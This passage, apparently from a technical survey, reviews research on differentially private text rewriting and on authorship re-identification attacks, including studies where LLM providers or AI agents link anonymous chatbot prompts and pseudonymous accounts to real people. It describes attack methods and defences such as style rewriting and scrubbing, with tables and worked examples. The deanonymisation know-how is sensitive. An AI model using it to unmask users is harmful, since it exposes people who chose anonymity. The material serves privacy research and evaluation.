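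The second trial also suggests that the text attacker was weak. The rewrite shares the word "restriction" with the true source and almost nothing with the question about a meal on a flight, so most people would choose correctly. A larger language model probably would too, and then the order of DP-MLM and DP-Prompt might change again. The broad split between the methods is well supported, but the order of two methods adjacent in the ranking depends on the attacker.

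### The evidence before decoding

Li and colleagues also attacked the noisy embeddings of ADePT and DP-BART before the decoder turned them into words. The attacker compared the noisy embedding with the noise-free embeddings of the candidates and picked the nearer one. The empirical ε rose steadily with the stated ε and came close to the ceiling for both methods, but it stayed near zero for attackers who had only the decoded text.

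So much evidence survives because the noise is spread over thousands of dimensions. At ε = 500, the version of DP-BART with 3,640 active dimensions needs noise with a standard deviation of about 0.44 in each dimension. The total length of the noise is then about 26, more than four times the clipped embedding's length of about 5.7. But only the noise along the line between the two candidates can make the attacker choose wrongly. Suppose their embeddings are 4 apart, a third of the greatest distance that clipping allows. To cause an error, the noise would have to exceed 2 in that direction, which is over 4.5 standard deviations and happens about twice in a million trials.

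The decoder uses this evidence less effectively. It must produce a plausible sentence from an embedding that is mostly noise, and the result often has no visible connection to the source. The post-processing rule guarantees only that decoding does not harm privacy, but the gap between the two tests shows that decoding can greatly improve protection against these attackers. A service that skipped decoding and released DP-BART's noisy embedding would lose that added protection, even though its stated ε would be the same.

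### Two curves that should rise

DP-BART's empirical ε falls when the stated ε rises from 1,000 to 2,500, although less noise should make the source easier to recognise. Li and colleagues attribute this to clipping, which changes the embedding before any noise is added. When there is little noise, they argue, the decoder receives an embedding close to the clipped one and outputs text memorised in training. Some outputs at 2,500 are stock phrases, such as "The following is a rush transcript".

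Earlier results do not fit this explanation well. When Igamberdiev and Habernal trained classifiers on text from the same version of DP-BART, scores at ε = 2,500 matched or exceeded those at ε = 1,000 on four of five collections. On SNIPS, F1 rose from 0.80 to 0.85. With no noise, a closely related version scored 0.98, the same as the original text, so clipping alone does not make the decoder produce stock phrases. Igamberdiev and Habernal also trained a separate model for each ε, so the two points on the curve may come from different decoders, one of which happens to be worse.

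The noise may also have been calculated with the wrong formula. Li and colleagues report that the ratio of the embedding's length to the noise's length was 0.41 at ε = 250, 1.60 at 1,000 and 4.07 at 2,500. These values match the textbook formula for Gaussian noise with 3,640 dimensions and δ = 0.00001. But they write that they used the version that is valid for large ε, which would give a ratio of only about 0.5 at 2,500. The error appears to be in either the analysis or the rewriting itself. If it was in the rewriting, DP-BART's true ε at a stated 1,000 was about 22,000.

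DP-Paraphrase's curve is flat for a simpler reason. The reconstruction was trained to paraphrase on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that mostly describe everyday scenes, and it writes such sentences whatever its input. For the SNIPS command about music, it produced "The people are on the internet" and similar remarks. At ε = 2,500 it gave "The" a probability of 71.6% as the first word, while "listen" never got more than about 0.2% at any setting tested. The experiments in *DP-MLM* had used the same reconstruction, and the similarity between its output and the original Yelp reviews also barely changed, from 0.34 at ε = 10 to 0.36 at ε = 250, while DP-Prompt's rose from 0.12 to 0.76. The flat curve therefore reflects this particular GPT-2 model, and a better paraphraser with the same formal guarantee could leak much more.

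### Gender as a cross-check

To see whether the empirical ε reflects other kinds of leakage, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier to infer gender from rewritten Trustpilot reviews. They report that the token-level methods, which had the higher empirical ε, protected gender less well but kept the text more useful.

By their description, however, they tested the classifier on original reviews. A real attacker would have a rewritten review and want to infer its author's gender. The test instead measures how well a classifier trained on rewritten reviews predicts gender from original ones. The classifier could score poorly because the rewrites look unlike normal prose, even if an attacker who trained on similar rewrites could infer gender from them.

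*DP-MLM* tested the classifier on rewritten reviews. The table gives the adaptive attacker's F1 as a percentage for the three token-level methods. The attacker scored 69.6 on the original reviews.

| Stated ε per token | DP-Paraphrase | DP-MLM | DP-Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.2 | 58.5 | 58.1 |
| 50 | 59.0 | 66.7 | 60.3 |
| 250 | 58.0 | 66.3 | 69.8 |

DP-Prompt's score at ε = 10 was the same in every training run, which suggests that the attacker always guessed the more common gender and that the chance level is about 58. Relative to that level, DP-MLM and DP-Prompt revealed most or all of the available evidence of gender at ε = 250, while DP-Paraphrase revealed almost none. This agrees with TeDA's ranking of these methods. The check is rough, though, because gender is hard to infer even from the original reviews, and the best attacker scores fewer than 12 points above chance.

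### What a low value leaves open

A high empirical ε is strong evidence of leakage, even when it is averaged over many texts, because LDP must hold for every pair of inputs. A low value does not guarantee privacy, because, like any attack score, it is an average and depends on the attacker.

Average attack success against DP-ST can be low even when some texts get no protection. When its software finds no subject-verb-object statement in a text, it returns the text unchanged. Suppose this happens to one text in ten, and the other nine are so garbled that the attacker can only guess. The attacker is then right in 55% of the trials, and the empirical ε is about 0.15, but anyone whose review was returned unchanged has no privacy. Li and colleagues tested DP-ST only on Trustpilot because extraction works reliably there, so such cases are probably rare in their results. That reliability would not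 protect someone who writes short or fragmentary messages.

DP-BART's near-zero score is open to doubt for a different reason. Three runs at ε = 1,000 turned the review "It slows the game performance a bit, but it's totally worth it!" into texts that all begin "It's that time of the year again!". Igamberdiev and Habernal's example for the same review and ε begins "It's that time of year again". Neither of TeDA's attackers has reason to connect this opening with a slow game. But DP-BART is public, so an attacker could run both candidates through it a few dozen times. If only one kept producing the phrase, the attacker could easily match it to the privatised text. These few examples don't establish how often this would work, though Li and colleagues describe the outputs at this setting as consistent from run to run.

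An audit by Arcolezi and Gambs shows how far an attacker's estimate can fall below the true ε. They tested binary local hashing, which uses a random function to reduce an answer to a single bit and then randomises the bit. Their estimate of ε was below 1 even when the stated ε was 10. The stated value is exact, because whenever the function gives two answers different bits, the released bit is exp(ε) times as likely with one answer as with the other. The estimate was low because the attacker chose at random among all the answers that fitted the released bit, instead of concentrating on those two.

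Matching is also a poor guide to author identification, as CMP's results on Yelp showed earlier. Meisenbacher and colleagues' *DP-MLM* gives another example, using 250 Yelp reviews by each of ten authors. At ε = 10, DP-MLM's rewrites had an average similarity of only 0.15 to their sources, but the adaptive attacker scored 62.4 at naming the author. At ε = 50, DP-Prompt's rewrites were much closer to their sources, with an average similarity of 0.49, but the attacker scored only 24.5.

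### When keeping the meaning counts as leakage

Any rewrite that preserves the meaning of its source is easy to match to that source when the alternative is a text about something else. A method that erased every trace of an author's style but kept the complaint about an oil change could therefore defeat every attempt to identify the author by style and still get the worst possible score in TeDA. For a reviewer who doesn't mind the complaint being public, that score would be misleading.

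The reply is that these methods claim LDP, which promises that nobody can reliably tell which of any two texts was the source. Li and colleagues test that promise directly, and a method that needs its readers to recognise the complaint should not make that promise at a small ε. The reply is sound as far as the LDP claim goes. The limit for two candidates also quantifies the conflict between LDP and usefulness described earlier. If a garage receives equal numbers of complaints and compliments, at ε = 1 it could sort at most 73% of the rewritten versions correctly. A method that lets readers understand individual messages therefore cannot also score close to zero against a competent attacker.

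Large collections are an exception, because a classifier can learn from many texts that each reveal very little. The sentiment classifier that scored 0.82 with DP-BART at ε = 250 was trained on about 1.9 million rewritten Amazon reviews with their true sentiment labels. A company that wants only to train such a classifier can accept rewrites that no reader could match to their sources, provided the reviewers do not mind revealing whether they liked the product.

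## Re-identifying chatbot users from their prompts

The matching attacks described so far compare a rewritten text with its possible sources. An AI company faces a different task when one of its customers starts using its chatbot anonymously. The company has not seen the new messages before, but it may hold hundreds of older ones the same person sent from a named account.

Several services now sell anonymous access of this kind. An anonymising proxy strips identifying metadata, such as the IP address, from a user's prompt and passes the text to a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which still has to read the prompt to answer it. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, PromptAnonBench, to test whether the provider can recognise its customers from what they write. The paper assumes that the proxy is trustworthy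 and that the provider answers every prompt normally while trying to work out who sent it.

### Who counts as a user

The benchmark contains more than 175,000 conversations from two public collections and uses only the users' side of each conversation. The first collection, WildChat, consists of conversations with OpenAI's models. The second, SWE-chat, consists of sessions in which programmers instruct coding agents, AI systems that write and run code. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected sessions from developers who had installed a logging tool and let it publish them alongside their code. The researchers warn that such early adopters may not be typical of people who use coding agents. Pham and colleagues used two thirds of an earlier release of about 6,000 sessions. The collection has since grown to almost 18,000.

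| | WildChat | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 25,357 | 146 |
| Conversations | 172,509 | 3,989 |
| Average conversations per user | 7 | 27 |
| Median words per conversation | 45 | 58 |

These are short texts for authorship research. In IMDb62, a collection of film reviews that researchers often use, the median is 274 words.

WildChat has no usernames, so Pham and colleagues define a user by a scrambled IP address plus the browser type and preferred language sent with each request. Someone who changes phones therefore counts as a new user. Pham and colleagues argue that such splits can only lower the measured success of an attack. However, two colleagues who share an office connection and use the same browser and language setting would count as one user, and a match between them would wrongly count as a success.

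For SWE-chat, the identity is a username on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. When no username is available, it is the name of the repository (the folder that holds a project's code), unless the repository is linked to several users. Some "users" are therefore projects. Pham and colleagues removed usernames, repository names, file paths and web addresses from the prompts, so the attack could not use them to identify users.

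They also removed many near-copies from WildChat. When conversations from several users shared the same first or last 50 characters, they deleted all of those conversations, because most came from automated programs. When the matching conversations came from a single user, they kept the two earliest. A person who pastes the same instructions into every conversation could therefore leave one copy in the provider's records and another among the anonymous prompts. A real provider could also exploit this habit, but it has little to do with writing style.

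### Accepting or rejecting a match

Pham and colleagues sorted each collection by date and treated the most recent quarter of the conversations as anonymous, as if everyone had switched to the proxy on the same day. They used Google's Gemini Embedding 2 to turn each conversation into a list of 3,072 numbers. The simplest attack is nearest-neighbour matching, in which the provider guesses that the author of the closest known conversation also wrote the anonymous one. A second attack compares the anonymous conversation with an average of each user's known conversations, and a third trains a logistic regression classifier to choose among the users.

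Some people who use the proxy have never had an account with the provider, so the known conversation closest to their prompts belongs to somebody else. Researchers call this an open-set problem, because the true author may be missing from the list of candidates. To allow for this, the attacker rejects any match whose confidence falls below a threshold.

The identification rate is the share of users with a known history for whom the attacker correctly links at least one conversation. The false acceptance rate is the share of users without a known history for whom the attacker accepts at least one match. Suppose a provider has old conversations by Ana, Ben and Carla, and receives these seven anonymous ones.

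| Real author | Known history | Owner of the nearest known conversation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | Ana | 0.91 |
| Ana | yes | Ben | 0.62 |
| Ana | yes | Carla | 0.58 |
| Ben | yes | Carla | 0.83 |
| Ben | yes | Ben | 0.74 |
| Dan | no | Ana | 0.79 |
| Eve | no | Carla | 0.66 |

With a threshold of 0.80, the provider accepts two matches. It identifies Ana but mistakes Ben for Carla, so the identification rate is 50% and the false acceptance rate is zero. With a threshold of 0.70, it also identifies Ben, which raises the identification rate to 100%, but it mistakes Dan for Ana, which raises the false acceptance rate to 50%.

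At the lower threshold, the provider attributes one of Ben's conversations to Carla, but neither rate counts this as an error. Ben still counts as identified, and the identification rate is 100% even though the provider has linked only two of Ana and Ben's five conversations to the right person.

### How many users the attack found

The table gives the results with the threshold set so that the attacker wrongly accepts 10% of outsiders.

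| | SWE-chat | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous users with a known history | about 30 | 500 to 1,500 |
| Identified at least once | about 50% to 75% | up to about 10% |
| Identified by random guessing | at most 5% | at most 1% |

The SWE-chat result is striking, but it comes from so few people that the difference between 50% and 75% is only seven or eight users. The SWE-chat users had also written about four times as many conversations each as the WildChat users, which gave the attacker more chances to identify them.

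A false acceptance rate of 10% can produce many wrong matches. Suppose 1,000 people with a history and 5,000 without one use a proxy, and the attack performs as it did on WildChat. The provider would correctly identify about 100 people and wrongly match about 500 outsiders. It could use the results as leads, but most of the names would be wrong. With 30 people in each group and the SWE-chat rates, it would correctly identify between 15 and 23 people and wrongly match three outsiders.

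The attack weakened when the provider had only older conversations, though it still did much better than guessing. This may be partly because people's subjects and habits change over time, but the set of users with a history also changed, so these comparisons do not follow the same people. Giving the attack more history did not reliably help, and sometimes hurt, because it also added candidates.

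Character n-grams, or short runs of letters, did worse than embeddings on SWE-chat. On WildChat, logistic regression with four-character runs matched or slightly beat the embeddings at low false acceptance rates. As in the fan fiction experiment, the runs may have captured names instead of style. They can also capture the language of the conversation. Pham and colleagues restricted SWE-chat to English because language alone would identify the few users who wrote in other languages, but they describe no such filter for WildChat. If only three known users write in Estonian, anyone can narrow an Estonian prompt down to three people, so random guessing among all users is a weak baseline.

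### Grouping conversations by an unknown author

A provider that can't name a user might still work out which anonymous conversations came from the same person. It could then build a profile of that person, and identifying them in one conversation would identify them in the rest.

Pham and colleagues tested several clustering methods, which group conversations without requiring the number of authors in advance. The simplest links every pair of conversations whose embeddings are closer than a set distance, and treats each connected group as one author. The researchers scored the groups with BCubed. For each conversation, precision is the share of its group written by the same author, and recall is the share of that author's conversations that ended up in the group. BCubed averages each over all conversations and combines the two averages as F1 does.

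Suppose Ana wrote three conversations and Ben wrote two. A method groups two of Ana's with one of Ben's and leaves each of the other two on its own. The average precision is 0.73, the average recall is 0.53, and the combined score is 0.62.

The clustering methods scored about 0.45 to 0.6 on SWE-chat and about 0.4 to 0.5 on WildChat. Baselines that put every conversation in its own group, put them all in one group, or shuffled the labels scored between 0.1 and 0.3. A provider could therefore assemble partial profiles of people it had no record of, but many of these profiles would mix several people's conversations or miss some of one person's.

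### Three defences that changed little

Pham and colleagues then altered the prompts before running the attack. None of the three defences in their main tests substantially reduced the share of users the nearest-neighbour attack identified.

The first was *StyleRemix* (Fisher, Hallinan and colleagues, 2024), which measures an author on seven aspects of style, such as formality, sarcasm and the use of function words. A language model then rewrites the text to bring it closer to average on the aspects where the author differs most. On speeches by three American presidents, the best version cut a classifier's accuracy by 41%. Pham and colleagues used a simpler version that pushes every prompt towards formal language and the active voice, so their result does not test the adjustment to individual authors.

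There is reason to expect any version to struggle against this attack. Fisher and colleagues measured how well their rewrites preserved content by comparing their embeddings with those of the originals, and counted high similarity as a success. A rewrite that scores well on this measure therefore stays very close to the original in the kind of embedding space that a nearest-neighbour attacker searches.

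The second defence was a scrubber from OpenAnonymity, one of the proxy services. It instructs a language model to replace names of people, organisations, projects and places with placeholders, and to remove emojis, catchphrases and unusual capitals. In one example from its instructions, a request to draft an update for Atlas Payments about Incident Bluebird becomes a request for [ORG_1] about [PROJECT_1]. In another, the scrubber should leave "Summarize tradeoffs between TCP and QUIC for lossy mobile links" unchanged because it contains no names and no obvious quirks. Scrubbing would therefore not hide the unusual interests of someone who asks about mobile networking every week.

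Pham and colleagues designed the third defence, PromptEmbad, to mislead the embedding model itself. It appends a message claiming that the conversation is about something else, such as beekeeping. A search program tries many versions of this message and keeps those that move the embedding furthest. PromptEmbad disrupted clustering more than the other defences, but barely changed how many users the attack identified. Pham and colleagues also concede that a provider who knows about the trick could look for the extra message.

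To measure usefulness, a language model rated how much of each original conversation survived, on a scale from 1 to 5. On SWE-chat, the scrubber averaged about 4.8, StyleRemix 4.5 and PromptEmbad a perfect 5. PromptEmbad's score is weak evidence of usefulness, because the judge was instructed to ignore added messages. The message about beekeeping might well make a chatbot's replies worse.

In an additional test on SWE-chat, DP-MLM with a privacy budget of 100 per word made the conversations unintelligible, with an average rating of 1.6, but the attack still identified about 40% to 50% of the users. The budget for a 58-word conversation adds up to 5,800, which is far too large to rule out re-identification.

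### Why one link is enough

Pham and colleagues attribute the weak effect of the defences to the identification rate counting a user as identified after a single correct link. A defence therefore has to protect every conversation. Suppose a user sends 20 conversations and the provider has an independent 10% chance of linking each one. The chance of at least one link is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Halving the risk for each conversation lowers this only to 64%. To bring it below 20%, a defence would have to reduce the risk per conversation to about 1%.

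This way of counting suits a user who wants to stay anonymous, since one identified conversation can be very harmful. But it can't fully explain the attack's success. If the defences had removed everything that distinguishes users, the attack would have done no better than guessing, however many conversations each person sent. Much of the evidence that the embeddings use must have survived the rewriting.

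### Recognising a person or a project

That evidence may mostly reflect the content of the prompts. A programmer who works on the same program for months keeps mentioning its features, its errors and the tools it uses, and deleting the repository's name leaves all of this in place. When the repository stands in for the user, recognising the project counts as identifying the user. Pham and colleagues also used an embedding setting intended for clustering, and their benchmark has no control for topic. Matching a developer's prompts about one project with the same developer's prompts about another would help to separate content from writing style.

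Experiments on other texts suggest that the problem is common. Li and colleagues compared 319 posts by 30 students. A general embedding model, built to represent meaning, separated the students fairly well, which the researchers attributed to the posts' content. A model trained to represent style regardless of content separated them better. But even style embeddings may still partly reflect topic. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) reports that models of Reddit users built on style embeddings became less accurate on forums missing from their training data.

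*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an attacker can learn from the topic alone. The study used 34 new research papers on language processing and Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic. Given five keywords about a paper and asked for two researchers who work on the problem, the model named an author in 12% of cases. With the title and abstract, this rose to 53%. Given the main text and asked to name an author directly, it succeeded for 76%. The main text adds the authors' style, but also more content, including citations of their earlier work.

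The same researchers had another model paraphrase texts to hide the author's style while keeping the meaning. For peer reviews that had never been publicly linked to their authors, the success rate of identification fell from about 41% to 15%. For research papers, Opus 5.5's success rate fell only from 35% to 31%. Hiding style can therefore help considerably with some kinds of text, but it does little when the subject already narrows the possible authors to a few people.

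Prompts about a long-running project probably resemble the research papers in this respect. To hide the project, a user would have to change details that the chatbot may need. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested both masking names and changing details on artificial interviews based on public information about real people. When names were masked in interviews whose subjects AI systems had identified, at least one system still identified the subject in 85% of cases. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones halved the systems' average accuracy. False details might be acceptable in a published interview, but a programmer who gives a chatbot false details about a database will get advice that doesn't fit the real one.

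*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) proposes a compromise called AURA, which looks for passages with contextual details that could identify someone and rewrites only those, while trying to keep the information readers need. Its designers tested it on interviews, where the reader wants general findings. A request for help with a specific piece of code is harder to rewrite without losing needed information.

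### Linking pseudonymous accounts

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) showed that language models can link pseudonymous accounts belonging to the same person at a scale impractical for human investigators. They deliberately use topic as their main evidence, which authorship researchers usually try to control for. Their system summarises what each account reveals about its owner, uses embeddings to find similar accounts, and has a language model compare the most promising ones. They tested it on people who had publicly linked their own accounts, and on single accounts that they had split in two. In the most favourable settings, it found about two thirds of the true matches, and 90% of its guesses were correct.

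Pham and colleagues also tried having language models choose among the best embedding matches, but their early attempts did not improve on the simpler attacks. This may be because the chatbot conversations, with a median length of about 50 words, reveal much less than the hundreds of comments Lermen and colleagues used for some of their profiles.

Lermen and colleagues also examined what happens when few accounts have a match to find. Let π be the share of accounts that have one. Among these, let t be the share that the attacker links correctly and w the share linked to the wrong person. Let f be the share of accounts without a match that the attacker links to anyone. The share of the attacker's guesses that are correct is then

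precision = πt / (πt + πw + (1 − π)f).

They report that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, a version of their attack could find about 9% of the matches with a precision of 90%. By their formula, the rate of false links among accounts without a match would have to be about one in a million. They tested only 5,000 such accounts, and seeing no false links among 5,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about six in 10,000, which would put the precision below 2%. The attack clearly works when many accounts have a match, but its reliability when matches are very rare is uncertain.

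An attacker who can search the web does not need a record of the user's earlier conversations. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI system 30 ChatGPT conversations from their own research group, with names, email addresses and file paths masked. The system combined clues about location, employer, research topic and career dates with public web pages, and correctly named one member of the group. The experiment shows that such an attack is possible but not how often it would succeed, because the group had at most 12 possible users and the researchers could confirm only this one identification.

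## Rewriting for release without a formal guarantee

A university that wants to share its students' forum posts with researchers has to protect thousands of authors, and the researchers need texts that still read like student writing. Ethics boards often forbid releasing such posts even with the names removed. In *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, Li and colleagues propose SEAMS, which rewrites each post so that the university could release the new version instead. SEAMS borrows steps from differential privacy but has no formal guarantee, so the only evidence that it protects students is how attackers performed against it.

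### How SEAMS rewrites a post

SEAMS first uses a language model to reduce the post to bullet points, which keep the content and drop the style. Another model replaces the post's academic content with slots such as "[concept or knowledge]" and leaves the connecting words as a template of its structure. SEAMS takes the style from other posts. It sorts the collection into clusters of similar style, such as brief, polite requests for help, and picks the 20 posts closest in style to the original from the same cluster.

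SEAMS splits these examples into five groups, keeping all of a student's posts in one group. A language model writes one candidate post per group, using the bullet points, the template and that group's examples. SEAMS converts the candidates to style embeddings, clips and averages the embeddings, adds Gaussian noise to the average, and releases the candidate whose embedding is nearest the noisy average. A quirk from one student's examples can therefore influence only one candidate, and a candidate unlike the other four is unlikely to be released.

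The noise affects only which of five finished texts is chosen, and the model wrote all five from private posts, so Li and colleagues do not claim differential privacy. The grouping also does not protect the student whose post is being rewritten, because that student's content and structure go into all five candidates. SEAMS does not remove names either, so the university would have to do that separately.

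### Ranking the true author among thousands

The attacker holds other posts by every student and ranks all the students by how likely each is to have written a given rewrite. Li and colleagues tested three such attackers:

- LUAR is an embedding model trained to place texts by the same author close together. The attacker scores each student by the most similar of that student's known posts.
- The second attacker does the same with Wegmann embeddings, named after Anna Wegmann, which represent style and are meant to ignore topic.
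- The stylometric attacker uses features such as function words, character n-grams, punctuation and sentence length. A logistic regression classifier looks at the differences between the rewrite and a known post and predicts whether one person wrote both.

The score is built from reciprocal ranks. An attacker who ranks the true author first gets 1 for that text, second gets 1/2, and tenth gets 1/10. Li and colleagues average these values and divide by the average that chance would give, so a ratio of 1 means the attacker does no better than a random ranking. With N candidates, a random ranking averages

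(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) / N.

Suppose there are ten students, and the attacker ranks the true authors of four rewrites first, second, fifth and tenth. The mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 4, or 0.45. Random ranking would average 0.29, so the ratio to chance is 1.54. If the author ranked first drops to second, the ratio falls to 1.11, although the attacker still has that author in the top two.

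The highest possible ratio depends on the number of candidates, so ratios from different collections are not comparable. The maximum is 3.4 with ten candidates and about 670 with 6,231, the number in the university's own collection.

### What the attackers still found

The table shows the ratio for the original posts, the ratio after SEAMS, and the percentage change.

| Collection | Candidates | LUAR | Wegmann | Stylometric |
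|---|---|---|---|---|
| University forum (private) | 6,231 | 70.3 → 35.5 (−50%) | 10.2 → 7.9 (−23%) | 6.2 → 5.9 (−6%) |
| Stanford online courses | 10,626 | 200.1 → 87.6 (−56%) | 88.1 → 35.7 (−60%) | 15.3 → 11.4 (−25%) |
| Stack Exchange questions | 5,702 | 123.5 → 55.4 (−55%) | 22.9 → 9.5 (−59%) | 31.4 → 12.4 (−61%) |

The risk fell for every attacker on every collection. LUAR's ratio fell by the most points on each collection, but by the largest percentage only on the private posts. The stylometric attacker's small drop on the private posts is less than the variation between runs with different random seeds.

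A ratio of 35.5 among 6,231 students corresponds to a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.053. An attacker could get about that score by ranking the right student 19th for every post, or by ranking the right student first for 5% of the posts and near the bottom for the rest. The second case would be much worse for the students who wrote that 5%.

Three other methods protected the private posts better but lost more of their style. The first gives the model only the bullet points and the template, without examples. The second, Embedding Space Aggregation, takes several such rewrites and picks the one nearest a noisy average. The third is DP-Prompt, run without clipping. Similarity scores are cosine similarities to the original post, multiplied by 100.

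| Method | LUAR ratio | Style similarity (Wegmann) | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 35.5 | 85.3 | 87.4 |
| Embedding Space Aggregation | 27.3 | 17.7 | 87.0 |
| Bullet points and template | 22.2 | 7.9 | 86.6 |
| DP-Prompt | 21.2 | −7.3 | 91.8 |

The style measure compares each rewrite with its own source, so a method scores higher for keeping the individual's style as well as the group's. It also uses the same embeddings as one of the attackers. The human evaluation has a similar problem. Students saw an original post and two rewrites, and chose the rewrite that "sounds more like it was written by the same person". They preferred SEAMS in 67% to 71% of judgments, depending on the competing method. Li and colleagues count this as a success, but it also suggests that a reader who knows a student's writing might recognise it in the rewrite.

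Someone simulating students needs the style, but someone training a classifier may not. Classifiers trained on SEAMS's output scored at most 1.8 points lower than those trained on the originals, and classifiers trained on DP-Prompt's output scored at most 1.1 points lower.

The steps borrowed from differential privacy made no measurable difference to the attacks. In a test on the private posts that ranked only students from the author's own style cluster, LUAR's ratio was 8.8 on the originals and 5.6 after SEAMS. It was 5.4 without the clipping and noise, 5.7 when SEAMS released one of the five candidates at random, and 5.6 when it wrote only one candidate from all 20 examples. The differences among these four versions of SEAMS are within the variation between seeds. Most of the protection probably comes from rewriting from a summary and a template.

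The same test included an attacker who ignored style and matched posts by meaning. SEAMS lowered this attacker's ratio by only 3% to 10%, leaving it higher than LUAR's on all three collections. On Stack Exchange, it was 14.2, compared with 7.3 for LUAR. Students tend to post about the courses they take, and that clue remains when a rewrite preserves the question.

### Attackers who had not trained on rewrites

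The LUAR and Wegmann attackers were static. Neither embedding model had been trained on SEAMS's output, and both attackers compared rewrites with original posts. Li and colleagues do not say whether the stylometric classifier's training pairs included any rewrites.

An adaptive attacker could run SEAMS, whose code and prompts are public, on the posts they already hold, then compare the results with the released rewrites or train LUAR to recognise authors after rewriting. Training on rewrites nearly doubled the BERT attacker's score against DP-Prompt on film reviews.

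Adaptive attacks might also change the ranking of the methods. DP-Prompt turns casual student posts into formal prose, so its rewrites differ more from the originals than SEAMS's do. Some of DP-Prompt's apparent advantage may come from confusing attackers who expect casual posts.

### Pooling many texts by one author

Li and colleagues' attackers also considered one rewrite at a time, whereas people often post repeatedly under the same pseudonym. In *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026) tested an attacker who pools those posts. They collected two bundles of up to 16 posts from each of 250 Reddit users who had written about financial hardship, and rewrote every post. The attacker then used LUAR to try to match each bundle to the other one by the same user. A match doesn't reveal a name by itself, but it would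 expose someone who had put their name to one of the bundles.

Pooling helps because traces of the author recur across rewrites while other variation does not. If each rewrite's embedding is the author's remaining signal plus independent random variation, averaging 16 embeddings keeps the signal and cuts the variation to a quarter.

Their own method, AAST, chooses the rewrites of a bundle together. It summarises each post, has a language model write four versions from the summary, and discards the two most similar to the original. For each remaining version, it calculates

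0.6 × (similarity to the user's other bundle) − 0.4 × (similarity to the nearest bundles by other users),

where the bundle in question includes that version. Lower is better. A version with similarities of 0.80 and 0.70 scores 0.20, while one with 0.70 and 0.65 scores 0.16 and would be preferred.

The table shows how often the right user was among the attacker's top eight guesses. Random guessing would succeed 3.2% of the time. KiP and JAMDEC are earlier methods that hide an author's style one text at a time.

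| Posts per bundle | Original | KiP | JAMDEC | AAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.6% | 17.6% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| 8 | 100% | 86.4% | 41.6% | 31.8% |
| 16 | 100% | 97.8% | 74.8% | 60.7% |

The attacker did little better than chance against AAST with one post per bundle, but with 16 it ranked the right user in the top eight more than half the time. Someone who had tested only single posts would have concluded that AAST hides its users almost completely.

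Even these figures may make AAST look more protective than it is, because it uses LUAR to choose its rewrites, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore added an attacker that counts words and character n-grams, which ranked the right user in the top eight for 22.4% of the 16-post bundles. They call this attacker independent, but AAST's last step favours versions whose character n-grams differ from those in the user's other bundle, so this test is not fully independent either.

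### When a rewrite gives each author a new signature

Adapting a rewrite to the text's author can make that author easier to identify. In *Privacy-Preserving Text Sanitization for Distributed Agents Collaboration via Disentangled Representations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took 500 emails from each of seven Enron employees and tried to name the sender after several kinds of rewriting. One attacker used the frequencies of words and word pairs, and the other used sentence embeddings. Random guessing gives an F1 of 0.143.

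| Rewriting method | Word-frequency attacker, F1 | Embedding attacker, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.825 | 0.691 |
| JAMDEC | 0.816 | 0.696 |
| StyleRemix, same target for everyone | 0.737 | 0.664 |
| StyleRemix, adapted to each author | 0.970 | 0.845 |
| DiSan, their own method | 0.221 | 0.203 |

The adaptive form of StyleRemix, designed by Fisher and colleagues, changes different aspects of style depending on the author's habits. Liu and colleagues give this as the reason for the rise to 0.970. If StyleRemix makes all of one employee's emails more formal and all of another's more sarcastic, a classifier can tell the two apart just by recognising the change, which may be more consistent than either employee's original style.

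A static attacker would probably have missed this, because the new signatures are not in the original emails. Liu and colleagues appear to have trained their attackers on rewritten emails, which would make the attack adaptive.

DiSan's low scores are harder to interpret. It separates a text's content from the style of its source and learns to write a version without identifying details. Liu and colleagues measured its usefulness on synthetic financial documents, where answers based on its output stayed close to the evidence. On those documents the word-frequency attacker's F1 fell only from 0.90 to 0.89, which they attribute to each source having its own types of document. The F1 fell sharply on the emails, but they did not measure how much of the emails' content survived, and a method that garbled the emails would also have lowered the F1.

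### Does formal noise add protection?

One can isolate the effect of the noise by running the same rewriting method with and without it. Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes (2025) did this in *On the Impact of Noise in Differentially Private Text Rewriting* with PrivFill, which blanks out each sentence of a text in turn and has a language model fill the gap from the surrounding sentences. In a review of an optician, "Simply the best" became a longer sentence praising the shop's products. The private version, PrivFillDP, samples words with the same mechanism as DP-Prompt.

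The table gives F1 scores as percentages for versions all built on Flan-T5-large. The last column shows how well a classifier trained on rewritten BBC articles sorted articles by topic.

| Version | Yelp authors, static | Yelp authors, adaptive | Enron authors, adaptive | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 96.3 | 96.3 | 45.9 | 98.5 |
| PrivFill, no noise | 50.0 | 67.1 | 18.3 | 98.2 |
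| PrivFillDP, ε = 2 per token | 43.0 | 61.0 | 11.5 | 96.6 |
| PrivFillDP, ε = 1.33 per token | 25.3 | 35.8 | 8.2 | 90.0 |

The noise did protect authors. At the smaller budget, the adaptive attacker scored little better on Enron than it would have by always naming the busiest sender, which scores about 8. On Yelp, its score fell to roughly half what it was without noise. No version of PrivFill without noise protected authors nearly as well against an adaptive attacker.

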